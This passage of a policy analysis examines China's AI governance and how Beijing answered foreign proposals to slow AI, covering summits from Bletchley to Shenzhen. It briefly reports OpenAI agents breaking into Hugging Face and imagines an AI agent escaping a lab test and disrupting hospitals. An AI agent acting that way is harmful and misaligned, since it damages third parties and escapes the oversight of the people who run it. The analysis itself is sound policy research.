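| Mandatory standard on agents | In drafting, September 2026 | Compulsory once in force | Companies it covers | Possibly a release condition |
| General AI law | Under study, August 2026 | None yet | No one | Undecided |

### Numbers for adoption

The State Council was much more exact about growth than about safety. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are penetration rates above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It isn't clear how to measure this, since a person who asks a chatbot one question a month and a factory run by agents might both count. But local officials now have numerical targets and deadlines to work towards, which the safety texts don't give them.

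The plan's passage on safety repeats Xi's call for monitoring, warning and emergency response. Like Ding at Davos, the plan seems to treat safety and adoption as belonging together. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, makes the connection explicit in its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*, which describes innovation and application as a flywheel that needs a "safety core" if growth is to last. It also concedes that defences against AI's risks are still at an exploratory stage and that testing has become harder. If so, China set its adoption targets before it had reliable ways to check the AI systems it was adopting.

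Framework 3.0 fits the same approach. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision. OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes come with conditions for excusing companies from liability. A sandbox can reveal a fault before a product reaches the public, but it also lets a company launch something that stricter rules might have kept off the market.

### What the measures have cost

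Nothing in the table leaves Chinese laboratories with weaker models than they could otherwise have built. The filing rules take up staff time and can delay a launch, but a laboratory waiting for approval can go on training the next model. The rules' coverage is also patchy. The law firm Han Kun points out in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）* that a filing may not match the version or functions that a company builds into a product.

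Companies do not seem to expect Beijing to limit the size of models soon. On 22 September 2026, eight days after TC260 warned about self-improving AI, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, a common measure of a model's size. Xinhua reported that the company also planned to expand its cloud data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors.

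Some evidence also suggests that officials relax rules that cost companies money. In November 2022, the Cyberspace Administration issued rules requiring watermarks on AI-generated video. Nearly two years later, China Media Project found that some large companies removed the watermarks for paying subscribers, and that the authorities seemed to tolerate this. Enforcement may have improved since, but a regulator that did not insist on watermarks in 2024 was far from ready to order a company to abandon a training run.

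So none of these measures required a sacrifice large enough to signal that the leaders were willing to limit AI capability. The measures did take some work, including that of the 26 organisations that OhmyNews counts among the drafters of version 3.0, but the resources involved were trivial beside those needed for a large data centre. But this doesn't prove that the leaders are unconcerned. The plenum gave officials until 2029, and Chinese regulators often begin with advice and later turn parts of it into standards. Chinese laboratories were also already short of advanced chips, so leaders who worried about AI might have seen little need to hold them back further.

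The most explicit link between a model's capability and restraint comes from a company, DeepSeek. Its published policy has three levels, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If a new model is weaker than the best open-weight model in the world, DeepSeek may publish its weights. If the model matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier, publishing its weights first requires a risk analysis, strict safeguards, a test with those safeguards off, and explicit approval. If the model reaches the frontier, DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

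This could make DeepSeek less attractive to developers, because free weights are a large part of its appeal. But the levels depend on what competitors have done, not on a fixed measure of danger. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 80 on some test, the global frontier is at 100, and DeepSeek has a model at 90, which needs approval. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 92, DeepSeek's model drops to the lowest level without having become any safer. This makes some sense, since withholding a model does little good once a stronger one is freely available, but one careless developer can loosen the requirements for everyone who follows the same rule.

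Beijing may have had nothing to do with the policy. DeepSeek uses the term "systemic risk", which EU law applies to the most capable general-purpose models, so it may have had European regulators in mind. The policy, as reported, is also a condition that DeepSeek set for its own releases and can change.

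## How Beijing has answered proposals to restrain AI

Between November 2023 and November 2026, China responded to several foreign proposals about AI's dangers, most from governments and one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. Such responses are usually better evidence of a government's position than speeches it chose to give, because a government that receives a proposal has to accept it, refuse it or avoid the question.

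| Proposal | Date | China's response | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | November 2023 | Signed | None |
| Official talks with the United States on AI | May 2024 | Took part; no joint result | None |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Agreed | Use limit |
| Slower growth in AI capabilities, with chip controls on China kept | September 2026 | Criticised "fear-mongering"; gave no answer on pace | Closest to a capability ceiling |
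| A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Agreed | None; could carry the warnings a conditional halt needs |
| Sharing methods of testing models before release | November 2026 | General pledge to cooperate more on AI | None as proposed; could inform a release condition |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | November 2026 | Agreed, according to the US Treasury secretary | Use limit |

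China accepted proposals that let its laboratories keep training stronger models. The one proposal that would have slowed that training came with a demand that China stay behind in AI.

### Bletchley, Geneva and the nuclear statement

On 1 November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or developers failed to keep them in line with human intentions. This went further than any of the four main Chinese texts, none of which singles out frontier AI. But Britain, as host, led the drafting, so the declaration is weaker evidence of Beijing's thinking than the texts China wrote itself.

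The signatories agreed to study the risks together and left each country free to choose its own policies. They gave developers most of the responsibility for testing. They did not require anyone to withhold a model that failed a test or to stop training one.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, notes that the two governments held no further official talks on AI for two years.

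Biden and Xi made the statement on nuclear weapons when they met in Peru, six months after Geneva. MIRI summarises it as an agreement that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. The presidents affirmed something slightly narrower, that humans should control the decision to use them. An army could still let AI watch for incoming missiles, or even recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision. The statement is a limit on use, and neither side offered the other a way to check its compliance.

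### Amodei's essay and the Foreign Ministry's two answers

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the leading AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Lianhe Zaobao reported that he was worried about AI's increasing ability to improve itself and a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought progress would still look fast after a slowdown, and wanted to use the extra time to develop safety standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him.

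Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quoted his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He called for continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, though he accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. According to etnet, he did not want China to speed up AI development while the United States slowed down.

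On Monday, 14 September, reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the calls for a slowdown. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would get in the way of governing AI and served nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development", but did not say whether that development should be faster or slower.

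The Chinese wording is more ambiguous than the English. Guo objected to people "spreading threat narratives of all kinds" (散播各种威胁叙事), without specifying whether the supposed threat was AI or China. Amodei had warned about both, and Chinese officials have complained for decades about foreigners who portray their country as a threat. Guo was probably making that complaint at least partly, since he mentioned confrontation and competition in the same sentence. He almost certainly did not mean that every warning about AI was fear-mongering, because he warned about loss of control himself the next day.

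On Tuesday a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo for his view of the calls for a slowdown, and how China assessed the risk that people would use AI to make biological weapons. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026) contains the Chinese text of his answer. Guo began by closely paraphrasing what Xi had said about loss of control at the end of his July speech in Shanghai. In the English version that Rediff quoted, Guo wanted safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". He then described China's work on laws and ethical rules, mentioned the safety framework published the day before, and called for global rules made through the UN.

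Guo's answer was warmer than Monday's, but it didn't address the pace of AI development either. Like Xi, he asked only for safeguards that keep up with AI. He didn't go on to argue, as a supporter of a slowdown could, that if safeguards can't keep up, the remaining option is to slow the technology. He also didn't assess the danger of biological weapons, and referred only to preventing abuse and malicious use in general.

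Guo came closest to judging Amodei's proposal when he said that no single country or company could produce effective solutions on its own. This could be an objection to American companies setting the pace for everyone or, equally, an argument for a slowdown that all countries agree on through the UN, although he did not propose one.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had publicly gone further in 2023. He asked for a "stop button" and, according to the extract in MIRI's memo, for testing and evaluation across the "entire life cycle of AI", which would include training. The ministry repeated neither request when it was questioned in September 2026.

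Some newspapers reported that China had rejected the slowdown. The Russian daily Vedomosti (2026) said so in its headline, *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ*, and cited Bloomberg's judgment that the Chinese authorities showed no readiness to slow AI voluntarily. That judgment fits the domestic record of Chinese ministries, which have set targets for adopting AI and no limits on training it, but it goes beyond what Guo said. A spokesperson's answers also carry little authority, and Guo gave his within three days of a long essay by a foreign executive.

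### A slowdown with chip controls attached

Of the four kinds of limit, a slowdown most resembles a capability ceiling, because it applies without any danger sign, but the ceiling rises over time. Suppose laboratories would otherwise quadruple the computing power they use to train their largest models every year, and they agree to only double it. After three years they would be using 8 times as much as at the start instead of 64 times. They would still be building stronger models, but regulators and safety researchers would have longer to prepare for each one.

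Amodei's essay combined a slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead, so Beijing's reaction to it can't show what Beijing thinks of a slowdown alone. Chinese leaders who were worried about AI and wanted both countries to slow down would still reject the combination if they thought the harm of being held in second place outweighed the benefit of the slowdown. Leaders who weren't worried and saw the slowdown itself as a loss would reject it too. Only the worried leaders would accept an equal slowdown with no attempt to preserve the American lead.

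The chip controls were already in force, so Beijing couldn't remove them by criticising Amodei. This weakens the argument a little, because a government that badly wanted a slowdown could have welcomed the part of the essay about slowing down and attacked the rest. But any welcome would have helped Amodei, who was proposing a plan to contain China, and made Beijing's objections to the controls harder to sustain. The state-run Global Times attacked the essay in an editorial, calling it a "Cold War playbook" that only appeared to be about global security, according to ABC News.

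Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the computing power needed for frontier models. An American could answer that rivals can exchange test results or accident reports without selling each other chips. Her question is harder to answer for a slowdown, because the two countries would have to agree on how far each may develop its AI, and chip controls already set China back relative to the United States.

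The American government had also made Beijing no offer. Trump told reporters on Sunday that "whoever wins AI, wins", and on Monday he called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy", the Associated Press reported. If Guo had endorsed a slowdown that day, China would have been agreeing to something the American president had just refused, so even leaders who feared AI would have had good reason to keep quiet.

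An earlier proposal from Anthropic came closer to calling for a slowdown alone. On 4 June 2026, the company warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic called on the world's major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research. The article adds that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

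The commentator Chen Jing was harsher in *AI巨头喊“刹车”，小心被算计* (2026), published on the Global Times' Chinese-language opinion site. He told readers to beware of American companies that shout "brake", dismissed the fear that AI threatens human survival as absurd, and described self-improving AI as speculation. The timing of the share sale was a fair reason to suspect Anthropic's motives, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Chen was also not giving the government's view. In September, China's standards committee warned that AI was showing signs of accelerating self-improvement.

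The June reaction isn't clear evidence either, because Anthropic had already made itself unpopular in China. On 14 May it published a paper urging Washington to adopt tougher measures to slow Chinese AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). In one of the paper's scenarios for 2028, the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of global rules. A Chinese reader of that paper could easily suspect that the call three weeks later for everyone to pause was meant to preserve the American lead.

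Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has hinted at terms that Beijing might prefer. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that officials often use the account to signal their thinking. On 30 August 2026, the account said that the United States must prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. It also called for the participants to decide together what separates real security threats from "mere technological competition". Equal rules would be a reasonable basis for release conditions, or even for a halt that applied to both sides. But Beijing agreed to a dialogue anyway less than four weeks later, so the demand may have been a bargaining position.

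### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, as CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records.

Before their second meeting, at the White House on 24 September, Trump ruled out negotiating limits on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, he posted that AI would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also."

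Trump's claim is weak evidence of China's position. He made it before the talks, so he can't have been reporting what Xi said in them, although his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had discussed AI with his Chinese counterpart earlier that week. Xi gave a different impression in public that day, when he called for human control and said that competition between the two countries should be "kept within bounds". But he didn't publicly propose a limit, so Trump may have been right that China wouldn't ask for one.

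Trump gave a different account after the talks. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters that "they" wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead. If he meant the Chinese, he was contradicting his own post, but he may have meant Americans who wanted a slowdown. He also said the two leaders had not spent much time on the subject.

The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". According to the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the next exchange would take place by November and the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

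Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and began disrupting American hospitals. Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. Beijing could use the channel to explain that it was an accident and share what its engineers knew about blocking the agent. But the channel is only useful if somebody uses it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. Aalok Mehta of CSIS thought a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

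At present, the channel would carry news of an accident only after it had happened, and it does not limit what laboratories build or release. It could become part of a conditional halt if the two governments also agreed on which incidents require a laboratory to stop and who would give the order.

The idea came mainly from Washington. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism. On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was giving up its preference for broad international rules. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel but that China was also willing to talk to the United States through the dialogue, according to China Review News Agency's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通* (2026). China had therefore accepted an American proposal that fell short of its stated preference. This is weak evidence against the diplomacy reading, because a private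 channel with Washington does little to impress developing countries.

### The Shenzhen summit

Bessent wanted the dialogue to do more than handle accidents. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share the best ways to evaluate and test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both countries used the same tests, each could block the release of any model that failed, but sharing the tests would not oblige either to do so.

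Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Beijing objected, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

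Xi did not make these talks conditional on getting chips, at least in public. This is weak evidence that he wants cooperation on AI safety for its own sake, though he also had strong reasons to keep Trump friendly while other disputes over trade and technology continued. He may also have needed American chips less than Washington supposed. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own.

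Bessent is the only source for the summit's most specific result. On 20 November he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Reuters reported the interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

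Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but in the published version he did not apply it to weapons. American descriptions can also overstate what China has agreed to. After the September summit, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but according to Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the Americans' wording. The military agreement may well be real, but until Beijing confirms it, it is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the 2024 nuclear statement.

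If Bessent is right, the new agreement covers much more than the nuclear statement, because armies make many major decisions that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It might also require China to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A strict rule that people must decide would take away some of that speed.

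But the rule may not be strict. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the rule would work or be monitored. They would have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves 60 targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved in every decision but has one minute for each. Liao warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice unless the rules specify which decisions people must make themselves.

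Even a strict version of the agreement would limit only how AI is used. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead. VOA reported that Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". As far as either government has disclosed, nobody at these three summits offered Xi an equal slowdown that both countries could verify, and he did not propose one.
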